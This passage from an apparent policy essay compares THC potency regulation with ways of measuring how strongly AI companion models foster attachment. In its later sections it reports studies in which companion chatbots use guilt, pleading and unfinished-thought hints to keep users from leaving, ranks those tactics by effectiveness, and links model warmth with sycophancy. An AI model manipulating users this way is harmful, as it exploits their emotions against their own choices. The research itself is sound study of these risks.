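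These limits mainly protect people from taking too much at once, especially children who find a packet of cannabis sweets. In 2025 the American College of Medical Toxicology recommended at most 5 milligrams of THC per portion and 50 per package, half of what Vermont permits. It reasoned that most young children who ate one 5-milligram portion could stay at home while a poison centre advised their parents. In Oklahoma, a four-year-old was unconscious for more than a day after reportedly eating a 1,000-milligram edible found at a playground.

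A serving limit does less to limit habitual use, because an adult can eat four servings. It is also hard to apply to loose flower, which has no natural serving.

In 2020, Tom Freeman and Valentina Lorenzetti proposed a standard THC unit of 5 milligrams for all cannabis products and methods of use. Researchers had been counting joints or days of use, which give little information about dose. Freeman and Lorenzetti wanted a unit similar to the standard drink for alcohol, which could make studies comparable and might later support advice to users. They chose an amount large enough for an occasional user to feel, but small enough to carry a fairly low risk of unpleasant effects. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse adopted the unit in 2021 for the research it funds, but stressed that the same quantity of THC can affect people differently.

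By this measure, the small joint in the table holds 12 units and the large one 40. But the unit measures the THC in a product, not how much the user absorbs. Much of a joint's THC is lost to burning and to smoke that drifts away between puffs. Someone who eats cannabis usually absorbs a small fraction of the THC, but the liver turns part of it into another intoxicating compound, and the effects start later and last longer than when smoking.

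Because tolerance varies, five milligrams of THC may be plenty for a newcomer but barely noticeable to a daily user. The unit also doesn't account for other compounds in the plant. Some researchers suspect that cannabidiol (CBD), which does not intoxicate, softens the effects of THC, though the Drug Policy Alliance calls the evidence mixed.

A standard THC unit is still useful because researchers can add up units across products and then study how tolerance and the way THC is taken change its effect. They could not do this by counting joints. A standard measure of emotional pull could be useful in the same way, even before anyone knows enough to set a limit.

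### Taxes that rise with THC

A potency tax leaves strong products on sale but makes them more expensive. Until October 2026, Connecticut charged 0.625 cents per milligram of THC in flower, 2.75 cents in edibles and 0.9 cents in other products. The tax was $1.25 on a gram of flower with 20% THC (200 milligrams) and about $1.88 on a gram with 30%.

Connecticut's THC tax did not fall when cannabis became cheaper. MJBizDaily's *Connecticut cannabis sales flat, but state collected more taxes. What happened?* reports that the average price of a gram fell from $12.51 in March 2024 to $7.22 two years later. At those prices, the tax on a gram of 20% flower rose from 10% of the price to 17%. Some products reached an effective rate of 35%. Sellers disliked this, though a health official might have welcomed it.

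MJBizDaily also reports that customers kept buying high-THC products. That doesn't prove the tax failed, since nobody knows what they would have bought without it. But a difference of 63 cents a gram between 20% and 30% flower was unlikely to change what many of them bought.

Connecticut has now replaced the tax with a flat 10.75% of the retailer's receipts, which is 78 cents on a $7.22 gram of any strength. If 20% and 30% THC flower both sell at that price, the tax per gram falls by 47 cents for the 20% flower and $1.10 for the 30% flower. New York had already dropped its own per-milligram tax in 2024. Illinois has a simpler potency tax, charging 10% of the price for flower with up to 35% THC and 25% for anything stronger. This gives producers there a good reason to stay just under 35%, but no tax reason to go from 34% to 20%.

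### Inflated laboratory results

Caps, labels and potency taxes all depend on a laboratory's measurement of THC. In most legal American markets, the producer chooses the laboratory and pays for the test. Many shoppers treat THC as a mark of quality and pay more for a higher figure, so laboratories that report high numbers win producers' business from stricter ones. Even without fabricated data, a producer can raise the result by sending in its best buds, and a laboratory can raise it by choosing the method that favours the client whenever the right one is unclear.

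In 2021, Michael Zoorob found signs of this in test results from Nevada and Washington state, where far more flower was reported at just above 20% THC than at just below it. Natural variation among plants wouldn't explain a jump at a round number, but sellers know that customers look for one.

Independent researchers have also bought cannabis in shops and retested it. In a study published in 2023, Anna Schwabe and colleagues tested 23 samples of Colorado flower. About 70% had THC levels more than 15% below the label, so flower labelled 20% THC would contain less than 17%. In a larger Colorado study of 277 products from 2025, labels were accurate to within 15% for 96% of concentrates but only about 57% of flower.

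Some of that gap arises because buds from the same plant can differ, whereas a concentrate is fairly uniform. But sampling error alone would make labels too low about as often as too high, and most of the errors Schwabe found favoured the seller.

A cap or a tax on THC gives producers a reason to understate it instead of inflating it. OLR's *An Act Replacing the Cannabis Total THC Tax with an Excise Tax* (2026) explains that Connecticut taxed the THC shown on the label. A grower who inflated a result from 20% to 25% therefore paid about 31 cents more tax per gram, a small penalty that the new flat tax has removed. Under a 35% cap, a producer whose flower tests at 36% has a reason to look for a laboratory that will report 34.9%.

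Connecticut lets a business repeat a failed test and release the batch if the new samples pass. If regulators apply the same procedure to potency, a batch exactly at the limit, with a 50% chance of passing each test, would have a 75% chance of passing when one retest is allowed.

Regulators can reduce the problem by buying products off the shelf without warning and testing them in a government laboratory. They would need a similar check on any AI company that chose and paid its own evaluators.

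### Dependence and psychosis

People who use high-THC products are more likely to meet the criteria for cannabis use disorder, which means being unable to control their use despite the harm it does. The Drug Policy Alliance accepts that association but points out that causation could run either way. Strong cannabis may make people dependent, or people who are already dependent may develop tolerance and look for something stronger, and both could happen in the same person.

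The evidence on psychosis is more worrying. In 2019 Marta Di Forti and colleagues compared 901 patients having their first psychotic episode, in Europe and Brazil, with 1,237 people from the same areas. Compared with people who had never used cannabis, daily users of cannabis with at least 10% THC had nearly five times the odds of psychosis, and daily users of weaker cannabis had about double the odds. That looks like a dose-response relationship, and The Lens reports that several other studies have found one. But people at risk of psychosis may also seek out strong cannabis to calm early symptoms, and it would be unethical to settle the question by giving teenagers strong cannabis for years.

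Advocates of potency caps sometimes cite studies that did not compare strong cannabis with weak. Researchers who followed about 463,000 Californian adolescents found more psychotic and bipolar disorders among those who used cannabis, but The Lens notes that they did not examine whether stronger products carried more risk. *S.278, Public Health Suggestions* (Sudhoff-Guerin, 2026), testimony on behalf of the Vermont Medical Society and three other doctors' groups, includes a news report of what appears to be the same study in its evidence for potency caps.

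The THC thresholds used in research also don't match the legal caps. Di Forti and colleagues set their high-potency threshold at 10% THC, and Sudhoff-Guerin warns about products above 15%, but Vermont caps flower at 30%. If the danger begins at 10% or 15%, most flower on sale is above that level and still legal. A study that puts 12% and 32% flower in the same "high-potency" group cannot show what Vermont would gain or lose by raising its cap to 35%.

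### Whether users adjust, and what caps achieve

Cannabis users partly compensate for strength, as smokers of "light" cigarettes did. Peggy van der Pol and colleagues (2014) observed 98 Dutch users smoking joints they had rolled from their own cannabis. Those with stronger joints inhaled less smoke but still took in more THC. How users smoked also predicted the severity of their dependence better than their estimated monthly THC dose did.

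Cinnamon Bidwell and colleagues reported something similar in 2020. They let 121 regular users in Colorado take as much as they liked of either flower or concentrate. The concentrate users had about twice as much THC in their blood but did not seem more impaired. They were used to concentrates, so tolerance probably explains much of this.

Both studies suggest that weaker products would lower some people's intake, though by less than the drop in labeled potency. Neither study tested a cap. To get the same amount of THC, a user would need only 17% more flower when switching from 35% to 30% THC, and 50% more concentrate when switching from 90% to 60%. Under the FDA's proposed nicotine limit, a smoker would need about 25 times as much tobacco to get the same nicotine. The cannabis caps are mild by comparison, and users could easily make up the difference.

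There is little direct evidence on the caps' effects. In 2022 the head of a Vermont growers' group called the state's caps an "experiment" and predicted that they could cut into sales, according to Seven Days, a local newspaper. Four years later, their effect is still unclear. The doctors testified that Vermont has the highest reported cannabis use in the country and that emergency visits are rising, but these figures don't show whether use would have been higher without the caps. To find out, researchers would have to compare Vermont with similar states before and after 2022, and measure how much THC people took as well as what they bought.

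Serving limits may have worked better. Sudhoff-Guerin writes in testimony that poisonings became less severe in states that reduced package sizes, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible because a toddler who finds one package can eat only what it contains.

### Connecticut and Vermont in 2026

In April 2026 Connecticut legislators voted to abolish the state's THC caps of 35% for flower and 70% for concentrates. Connecticut Mirror (2026) reported that the bill passed the Senate by 18 votes to 17, on a promise that another bill would soon restore the flower cap. In early May both chambers voted to restore it. The changes were due to take effect on 1 October, so the flower cap never lapsed.

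Connecticut removed its cap on concentrates, as the lawyer Westby (2026) explains in *Market-Moving Changes for CT Cannabis Ahead*. From October, shops could sell concentrates of any strength but could not sell flower above 35% THC. Legislators had argued mostly about addiction and psychosis, but they limited flower, the weaker product. They also required more products above 30% THC to carry a warning about psychosis.

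Representative Roland Lemar, who supported abolishing the cap, argued that the plant naturally limits its own potency and that "watering down" cannabis to meet a cap could introduce untested substances. The worry about additives makes more sense for oils than for flower, since growers can choose a weaker variety. In 2019 doctors linked an outbreak of severe lung injuries to vitamin E acetate, which illicit sellers used to thin THC oil. Lemar also said the cap put Connecticut businesses at a disadvantage against those in other states.

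On the other side, Representative David Rutigliano argued that stronger cannabis would make addiction easier, and several senators from both parties worried about children and mental health. The House majority leader, Jason Rojas, still thought a cap made little sense but agreed to restore it after senators raised concerns. He did not expect it to cause the industry problems, because it was so close to the plant's natural limit. But if hardly any flower exceeds a cap, the cap probably protects few people.

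The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to cannabis* (2026), as introduced in January, would have abolished the 30% THC cap on flower and raised the cap on concentrates from 60% to 70%. A Senate committee removed both changes before the bill reached the House, according to a correction by the trade publication Ganjapreneur. The House rejected a Senate plan to double the limit on THC in a package to 200 milligrams, as the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to cannabis, with amendments as proposed by the House* (2026) shows.

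Opponents of caps in both states and elsewhere fear that customers will turn to illegal sellers, whose products nobody tests. The Drug Policy Alliance makes this argument and adds that some medical patients need strong products. It prefers limits on advertising, prices that rise with THC, and a requirement that shops stock weaker options. The concern about illegal sellers is more convincing for concentrates, where a cap removes products that people already buy, than for flower, where it removes very little.

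Paul Armentano of NORML, a group that campaigns for legalisation, told The Lens that consumers treat very strong products as a novelty and settle on milder ones. His evidence is that flower outsells everything else. But flower is far stronger than it was in 1995, and the Drug Policy Alliance reports that strong products dominate the shelves in many states. Sales figures may therefore reflect what shops stock as much as what people want.

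In Washington state, Representative Lauren Davis has introduced at least five bills since 2020 to cap THC in concentrates or add other safeguards. Davis blames the cannabis industry for defeating most of them. Only one became law, a 2024 measure that requires shops to warn customers about psychosis.

Vermont's governor signed the state's bill in June. The final text, published by the Vermont Legislature, doubles the amount of cannabis a customer can buy at once, from one ounce to two. An ounce of the strongest legal flower holds about 8.5 grams of THC, so the most THC a customer can buy in a single purchase of flower rises to about 17 grams. Raising the THC cap to 35% without changing the purchase limit would have allowed about 10 grams.

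## Scoring how strongly a model seeks attachment

Researchers can test how strongly a companion model seeks attachment by sending it a set of messages and scoring its replies, and they can repeat the test on every new version. This is the closest equivalent to measuring the nicotine in tobacco, which chemists can do without asking anyone to smoke it. But nicotine is the same substance in every laboratory, whereas each team that scores replies has to write its own definition of attachment-seeking, and the definitions differ.

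### The 1–10 relationship-seeking score

Kirk and colleagues used a test of this kind to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They started with the prompts, because a model asked only for computer code has little chance to be personal. Three language models wrote the prompts from a description of the behaviour, some examples and a scenario, such as a user who wants a fact or one who wants comfort. Some prompts were ordinary user messages. Others asked the model how it would respond in a given situation, but the answers to these are weaker evidence, since a model may not behave as it predicts. Another model rated the prompts for coherence, relevance and realism, and the researchers discarded the lowest-rated 11%.

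They gave each model 100 prompts and collected one reply to each, for 10,000 replies in all. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored every reply from 1 to 10 against written criteria. The team counts simulated emotion and claims of lived experience as relationship-seeking, along with humour, displays of personality, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. If a user mentions a bad day at work, a reply that lists ways to raise the problem with a manager should score low, while one in which the model claims to have had days like that, and to have been hoping the user would come and talk, should score high.

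A score of 6 is hard to interpret on its own, so Kirk and colleagues also scored Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at several steering strengths. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) to strengthen or weaken one trait. The steering strength, λ, is the number by which they multiply the vector. At λ = 0 Llama behaves normally, at +1 it is much warmer, and at −1 much colder. People in the team's four-week trial talked to these same versions of Llama, so researchers can match a commercial model's score to a steering strength whose effects on people the trial measured. For example, the median model from 2025 scored about the same as Llama at λ = 0.28.

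As a final check against human judgement, the researchers asked 297 British adults to rate conversations with Llama at different steering strengths on six scales, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and to rank sets of replies from most to least relationship-seeking. The ratings rose linearly with λ while the text remained about as coherent as before, so people do notice differences in steering strength. This is a less direct check on the grader, because the participants judged one steered model, whereas GPT-4.1 scored a hundred models that differ in many other ways.

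Even if scores are perfectly accurate, a model that scores 9 may have less emotional pull than one that scores 7. In the trial, moderately relationship-seeking versions of Llama caused more attachment than the most relationship-seeking one.

### INTIMA: eight behaviours instead of one number

A reader also can't tell from a single score which behaviour produced it. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a benchmark from the AI company Hugging Face, scores eight behaviours separately.

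The researchers chose 53 detailed personal accounts from 698 posts in Reddit's ChatGPT forum that contained the word "companion". They sorted what people described into types, such as giving the AI a name, preferring it to people or using it in place of therapy. Language models then wrote 368 test messages covering 31 of these types. In one, a user tells the model that it is "the only one who truly understands me".

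The grader, an open model called Qwen-3, rates each reply as low, medium or high on eight behaviours. Four encourage companionship: excessive agreement, human-like expression, keeping the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than human company. The other four maintain boundaries: pointing the user towards other people, deferring to professionals, mentioning the limits of software, and declining a human role. One reply can do both. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered the message quoted above by saying "it means a lot" to hear this, then encouraged the user to nurture human relationships too.

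All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 showed this tendency most strongly and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. When users declared friendship or love, Claude was the most likely to decline a human role. When users disclosed a vulnerability, such as grief or loneliness, Claude and Gemma-3 were the least likely to set boundaries, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so more often. It isn't obvious which pattern is better for users, since a lonely person may need comfort more than a reminder that software has no feelings. A single INTIMA score would hide these differences, and calculating one would require deciding how much setting boundaries in one situation makes up for not setting them in another.

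### OpenAI's emotional reliance test

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) separates healthy engagement from emotional reliance, meaning signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The first version of OpenAI's test for this reliance used more than 1,000 difficult conversations, built around cases that existing models had handled badly. The model being tested wrote the next reply, and a grader decided whether that reply broke OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence.

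The score is the share of replies that do not break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives 97.6% for the October 2025 version of GPT-5 on a deliberately hard set of conversations, up from 50.7% for the August version. A model with a strong emotional pull could still score 100%, because it could be funny, attentive and charming enough to become somebody's favourite company without breaking a rule.

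The score also depends on OpenAI's own rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company applies stricter rules on emotional reliance to users it believes are under 18, and trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with them. The same affectionate reply could therefore pass if the user is an adult but fail if the user is a minor. If OpenAI relaxed its rules for adults, the model's score could rise even if the model didn't change.

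One published reply shows how far the tests differ. OpenAI gives it as a good answer to a user who likes talking to AIs more than to real people. The model writes that it is "really glad" the user enjoys their conversations, adds that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and ends by asking what makes talking to it feel easier. This reply would pass OpenAI's test. INTIMA's grader would probably credit it for pointing to other people, but also flag its human-like expression and its closing question, because INTIMA treats follow-up questions as a way to keep users talking. The reply might score near the middle of the relationship-seeking scale.

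OpenAI has since added a test with simulated users, described in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). A language model plays a difficult user and adapts its messages to the replies it gets. The grader checks every reply in the conversation, whereas the earlier test checked only the last one. The new test can catch a model that responds well at first but gives in after long pressure.

Counting replies can make the result look better than it is. Suppose 96% of a model's replies comply and violations fall at random. A conversation with 20 replies would have a 44% chance of containing no violations (0.96^20). Real violations probably cluster in a few conversations, so more than 44% would have none, but the bad ones would have more. A regulator would want to know the share of conversations with violations as well as the share of replies.

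OpenAI tests its voice models separately, on synthetic prompts. In 2026, its GPT-Live-1 model scored 0.91 for emotional reliance, and the older Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.72. The 0.91 is not comparable with the scores of text models, which are tested on different prompts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a broader test of about 2,900 sessions, in which one model probes the new model in simulated situations and another scores the transcripts on several dozen traits. The scoring model rates every transcript on every trait, including traits that the situation gave the new model no occasion to show. Anthropic therefore uses the scores mainly to compare models and warns that the absolute values are hard to interpret. Any average over prompts is hard to interpret in the same way because it depends on the mix of prompts, much as the DEA's average for THC depends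 on what the police happen to seize.

### Whether graders agree with people

A grader can't be more accurate than the human judgements that define a right answer. Experts often disagree about emotional conversations, far more than two laboratories disagree about the alcohol in a beer. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge whether replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

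OpenAI's other figures also suggest that an automated score can make an improvement look larger than it is. On the automated test, the October update cut rule-breaking replies by about 95%. In ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimates a cut of about 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired answers. Their baseline was different, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable, but a regulator who saw only the first would think the improvement was larger than the other two suggest.

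Some researchers use several graders and take the majority view. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) describes a study that repeated INTIMA's scoring with three graders instead of one. All three gave different marks in only about 1.57% of judgements, but this offers limited reassurance. With three possible marks, two matching marks are enough for a majority, and graders will agree easily on a behaviour that hardly ever appears. They may also share the same mistakes, which only a comparison with people would reveal.

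Wording can also mislead graders. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites an experiment in which superficial features, especially apologetic language, shifted graders' safety preferences by up to 98%. A grader might similarly reward a stock reminder that the user is talking to an AI, even if the rest of the reply is intensely intimate.

Reply length can also distort scores. Kaffee and colleagues found that longer replies were more likely to show any of their eight behaviours because they contain more text. Two equally warm models could therefore get different scores if one writes longer replies. OpenAI already adjusts for this in its tests of medical advice by deducting points for long answers. A companionship test could make a similar adjustment, although long answers may be part of what makes a model good company.

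### One reply and a long conversation

People become attached over weeks of conversation, but the relationship-seeking score and INTIMA both use only one reply to each prompt. Keeman and Keeman instead wrote 14 scripted conversations, each with ten user messages, and had a grader score every reply in the context of the conversation so far. They ran each script five times on each of three OpenAI models, which produced 2,100 replies.

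In their results, similar average scores obscured large differences at particular points in a conversation. GPT-4o averaged 8.4 out of 10 for recognising a crisis across all conversations, and the newer GPT-5-mini averaged 9.2. But in a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) similarly reports that conversations with nearly identical average scores for sycophancy and the reinforcement of delusions could develop very differently from one message to the next.

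Keeman and Keeman also tested whether newer models had lost their empathy, as people who missed GPT-4o complained. All three models averaged between 8.7 and 8.9 for empathy, with no significant difference. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had noticed a change in how the models handled risk and mistaken it for a loss of empathy. That is possible, but scores so close to the top of the scale leave little room for a difference, and a clinical definition of empathy may exclude the humour or familiarity that people missed.

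A fixed script has the same weakness as the old smoking machine, which took identical puffs from every cigarette. Real users adjust to the model, and if it is cold, some will give up and others will ask it to be warmer. Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, for example by asking a model to talk like a close friend. Models that had only been prompted to adopt a style moved by around 4 points on the 10-point scale, while steered versions of Llama barely moved. For an ordinary commercial model, the score therefore measures its manner before the user asks it to change.

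Simulated users solve part of this problem, but they respond to what the model writes, so two models no longer face the same conversation. A difference in scores may then come partly from the simulated user. A sensible test would probably use fixed scripts to compare models and simulated users to look for problems that the scripts miss.

Researchers also need to test the product that people use. Most automated tests send prompts through a programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software to a model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports large differences between results from the API and the chat interface. A low score through the API may therefore be weak evidence of how the app behaves.

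### Overlap with sycophancy

Warmer models also tend to be more sycophantic. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector to change how strongly Llama seeks relationships. When they raised the vector's strength from −1.5 to 1.5, Llama's average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. If people become more attached to a warmer Llama, part of the reason may be that it agrees with them more.

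According to Anthropic, some early users of Claude Sonnet 5 found it cooler and more reserved than its predecessor in personal conversations, and also less sycophantic. These were informal impressions, but they fit the pattern in Llama.

*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) found that the overlap can also confuse graders. The researchers had Claude write 30 dialogues between a user and a chatbot. Ten showed a parasocial relationship (a one-sided bond, such as a fan's with a television presenter), ten showed a chatbot that was merely sycophantic, and ten showed neither. After each message, a grader (also a Claude model) read the dialogue so far and voted five times on whether the relationship was parasocial. The table shows how many dialogues the grader flagged, depending on how many votes the researchers required.

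| Votes needed to flag a dialogue | Parasocial | Only sycophantic | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The grader made no mistakes when it required unanimous votes, but with a simple majority it mistook most of the flattering chatbots for parasocial ones. The perfect result is also fragile, because one family of models both wrote and judged the dialogues, and only 20 of the dialogues were harmless. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless dialogue in ten would still have about a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

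Such errors matter more in everyday use, where parasocial conversations are rare. If one conversation in a thousand were parasocial, a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

Rath and colleagues designed their grader to interrupt harmful conversations, so it makes sense for it to read both sides. In four of the ten parasocial dialogues, a message from the user triggered the unanimous vote. In one of those, it was the user's opening message, "You're the only source I trust now." That may be a good reason to worry about the user, but the chatbot had not yet replied. A test of the product has to score the model's replies and treat the user's messages only as context.

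To separate the effects of warmth and flattery, researchers would need one model that is warm but willing to disagree and another that is cold but flattering. If people became attached only to the first, a limit on relationship-seeking would target the right behaviour. INTIMA cannot be used to test this because it counts excessive agreement as a companionship behaviour.

### What happens when users say goodbye

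Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring something much narrower, such as how companion apps reply when a user tries to leave, which De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Across three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell from the user, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

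The researchers ran 200 conversations on each of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers checked each reply to the farewell for six kinds of manipulation, including guilt, pressure to answer and hints that the user would miss something. The two agreed almost perfectly, far better than OpenAI's clinicians had, probably because a plea not to leave is easier to recognise than an unhealthy conversation.

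The researchers found manipulation in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, or 374 of 1,000 replies in total. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none in 200 replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to a random selection of popular characters, so those figures depend on both the model and the character, and other characters might give different results.

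De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time stayed |
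|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The most effective reply hinted at something left unsaid, and people sent nearly 16 times as many messages after it as after the neutral one. This is partly because they had to respond to find out what the hint meant.

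In a second experiment, with 1,160 adults, the hint made participants more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more, so they were not staying for fun. The hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. In the first experiment, the pushier replies also made some people angry enough to answer back. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

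Users' complaints would be a poor guide to which tactics work. De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 other people one of the six endings and asked how likely they would be to stop using such an app. On a 100-point scale, the average answer was 74 for the grabbed arm, 46 for a neutral ending and 43 for the hint, which was not significantly different from neutral. An app maker could therefore use the hint, the most effective tactic, with little fear of annoying its customers.

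The goodbye study links a chatbot behaviour that anyone can count to what users do, which INTIMA and OpenAI's test cannot do. But it measured only how much longer people stayed after a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Someone who stays 98 seconds out of curiosity or anger has not become attached to it.

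## Measuring how much attachment a model causes in people

To measure emotional pull directly, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk for four weeks to one of five versions of the same model, from very cold to very warm. Donny and colleagues ran a similar trial in which they gave smokers cigarettes with different amounts of nicotine.

### How a steering vector can act as a dose

The nicotine trial required cigarettes that differed in little besides nicotine content. Kirk and colleagues likewise needed versions of a model that differed mainly in how much relationship-seeking behavior they showed. They created these versions by adding a steering vector to Llama-3.1-70B.

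Llama processes text in a sequence of layers. At each layer, its activations form a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. If h is that list at one chosen layer, the steered model replaces it with

h + λv

where v, the steering vector, is another list of the same length and λ is the steering strength. Suppose, to keep the example small, that each list has only two numbers, with h = (2, 5) and v = (1, −2). At λ = 0.5 the result is (2.5, 4), and at λ = −1 it is (1, 7). The later layers carry on from the altered numbers, and the reply comes out warmer or colder.

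The team trained v on nearly 16,000 examples written by language models. Each example paired a conversation with two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and one aloof. Training left Llama itself unchanged and adjusted only the numbers in v, so that adding v would make the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the aloof reply less likely than in ordinary Llama, and subtracting v would do the opposite. The team trained 32 vectors, on two sizes of Llama and at different layers, and kept one at layer 31 of the larger model. It changed the warmth of the replies a lot and reduced their coherence only slightly.

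λ works as a dose because it changes the model's behaviour in small, predictable steps. Raising λ by 1 raised a grader's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a 10-point scale. When the researchers instead wrote prompts asking for matching levels of warmth, each step moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.83 points and GPT-4o by only 0.78. A steered model also mostly ignores requests to change its manner, so participants got roughly the dose the researchers had assigned.

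The model's performance on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding stayed within 2–5% of normal between λ = −1 and λ = 1. It fell further at ±1.5, so the researchers kept the trial within the narrower range. Even within it, sycophancy rose with λ, so the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

A law cannot use λ as its unit the way it can use milligrams of nicotine, which are the same in any tobacco. λ = 0.5 means half of one particular vector in one particular model, and another team's vector would have its own scale.

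### Five doses over four weeks

In spring 2025 the team recruited 2,028 British adults, matched to the population by age, gender and race. The team randomly assigned each person a steering strength of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with about 400 people at each. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, a total of 100 to 200 minutes.

The researchers also randomised what people talked about. Half discussed their own lives, choosing from 25 topics such as health, work and relationships. The other half debated British policy proposals with the model, which always argued for them. Half the participants used a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the rest started afresh each time.

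After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the model had been. Every Friday, they also rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about attachment. The statement that measured separation distress was "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end, and dropout rates were similar across versions. This matters because if people bored by the coldest model had left early, those who remained would have made it look more appealing than it was.

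Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers randomised the doses within this group too, but not who joined which study, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

### Liking faded, but attachment did not

In the first session, people rated the warm versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (λ = −0.5 and −1). By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. A developer who tested only first conversations would have measured a lead almost three times as large as the one in the twentieth session. People never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful.

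Attachment was higher with the warm versions on all four measures. The table gives the average differences in points over the month and the difference in how likely people thought they were to seek AI companionship in future.

| Measure (0–100) | Warm versions compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.04 | no increase reported |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | +3.52 |
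| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.50 |

The 6.04 points of separation distress come close to a measurement of emotional pull as a regulator would need it.

The topic of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as the model's warmth did, partly because of the questions used to measure reliance. One asked whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and someone who has spent the week discussing their marriage is more likely to say yes than someone who has spent it debating the health service. Still, a fair comparison of two models would have to hold the topics constant, because otherwise a change in what people talked about could look like a change in the model.

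Giving the AI memory made little difference to people's attachment, although they clearly noticed it. They rated how well the AI remembered them at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without.

Kirk and colleagues argue that how much people wanted the model had begun to diverge from how much they liked it. Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the versions, and somewhat faster at higher λ, while the warm versions became less engaging. People also felt less understood over the weeks.

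This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the average difference in attachment. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model, and the faster rise at higher λ only just reached statistical significance. Some of the sadness may also have been about the study ending, since 93% of participants said they had enjoyed it and it paid £12 an hour. That would affect the warm and cold groups alike, so it casts doubt on the upward trend but not on the 6-point gap.

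At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. The pay was the same either way, so saying goodbye took unpaid time. Of those who had talked to the model for a month, 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which would put the single-session rate at roughly 28%.

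People who said goodbye reported more separation distress than those who didn't (66 points against 36), so the choice seems to reflect attachment. But it did not distinguish warm models from cold ones overall, because people with the coldest version also said goodbye often. Of those who said goodbye to it, 16% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions. Perhaps some of them had hoped for a kinder last conversation.

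### The dose-response curve

Attachment did not climb steadily with λ. It was highest at 0.5 and lower at 1, and the same was true of how engaging people found the model and how much they wanted AI companionship in future. To describe this, Kirk and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

attachment = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³

with b positive and c and d negative. Near zero the bλ term dominates, so more warmth means more attachment. At higher values the negative terms grow faster and pull the curve down. With the invented values a = 40, b = 6, c = −3 and d = −4, attachment would be 35 at λ = −1, 40 at λ = 0, 41.75 at λ = 0.5 and 39 at λ = 1.

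The team compares the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort some people feel at robots that look almost human. A machine that claims to have had a childhood, or declares strong feelings after a week, may put people off. Garbled replies probably don't explain the drop, since the text stayed coherent across this range in the earlier calibration study.

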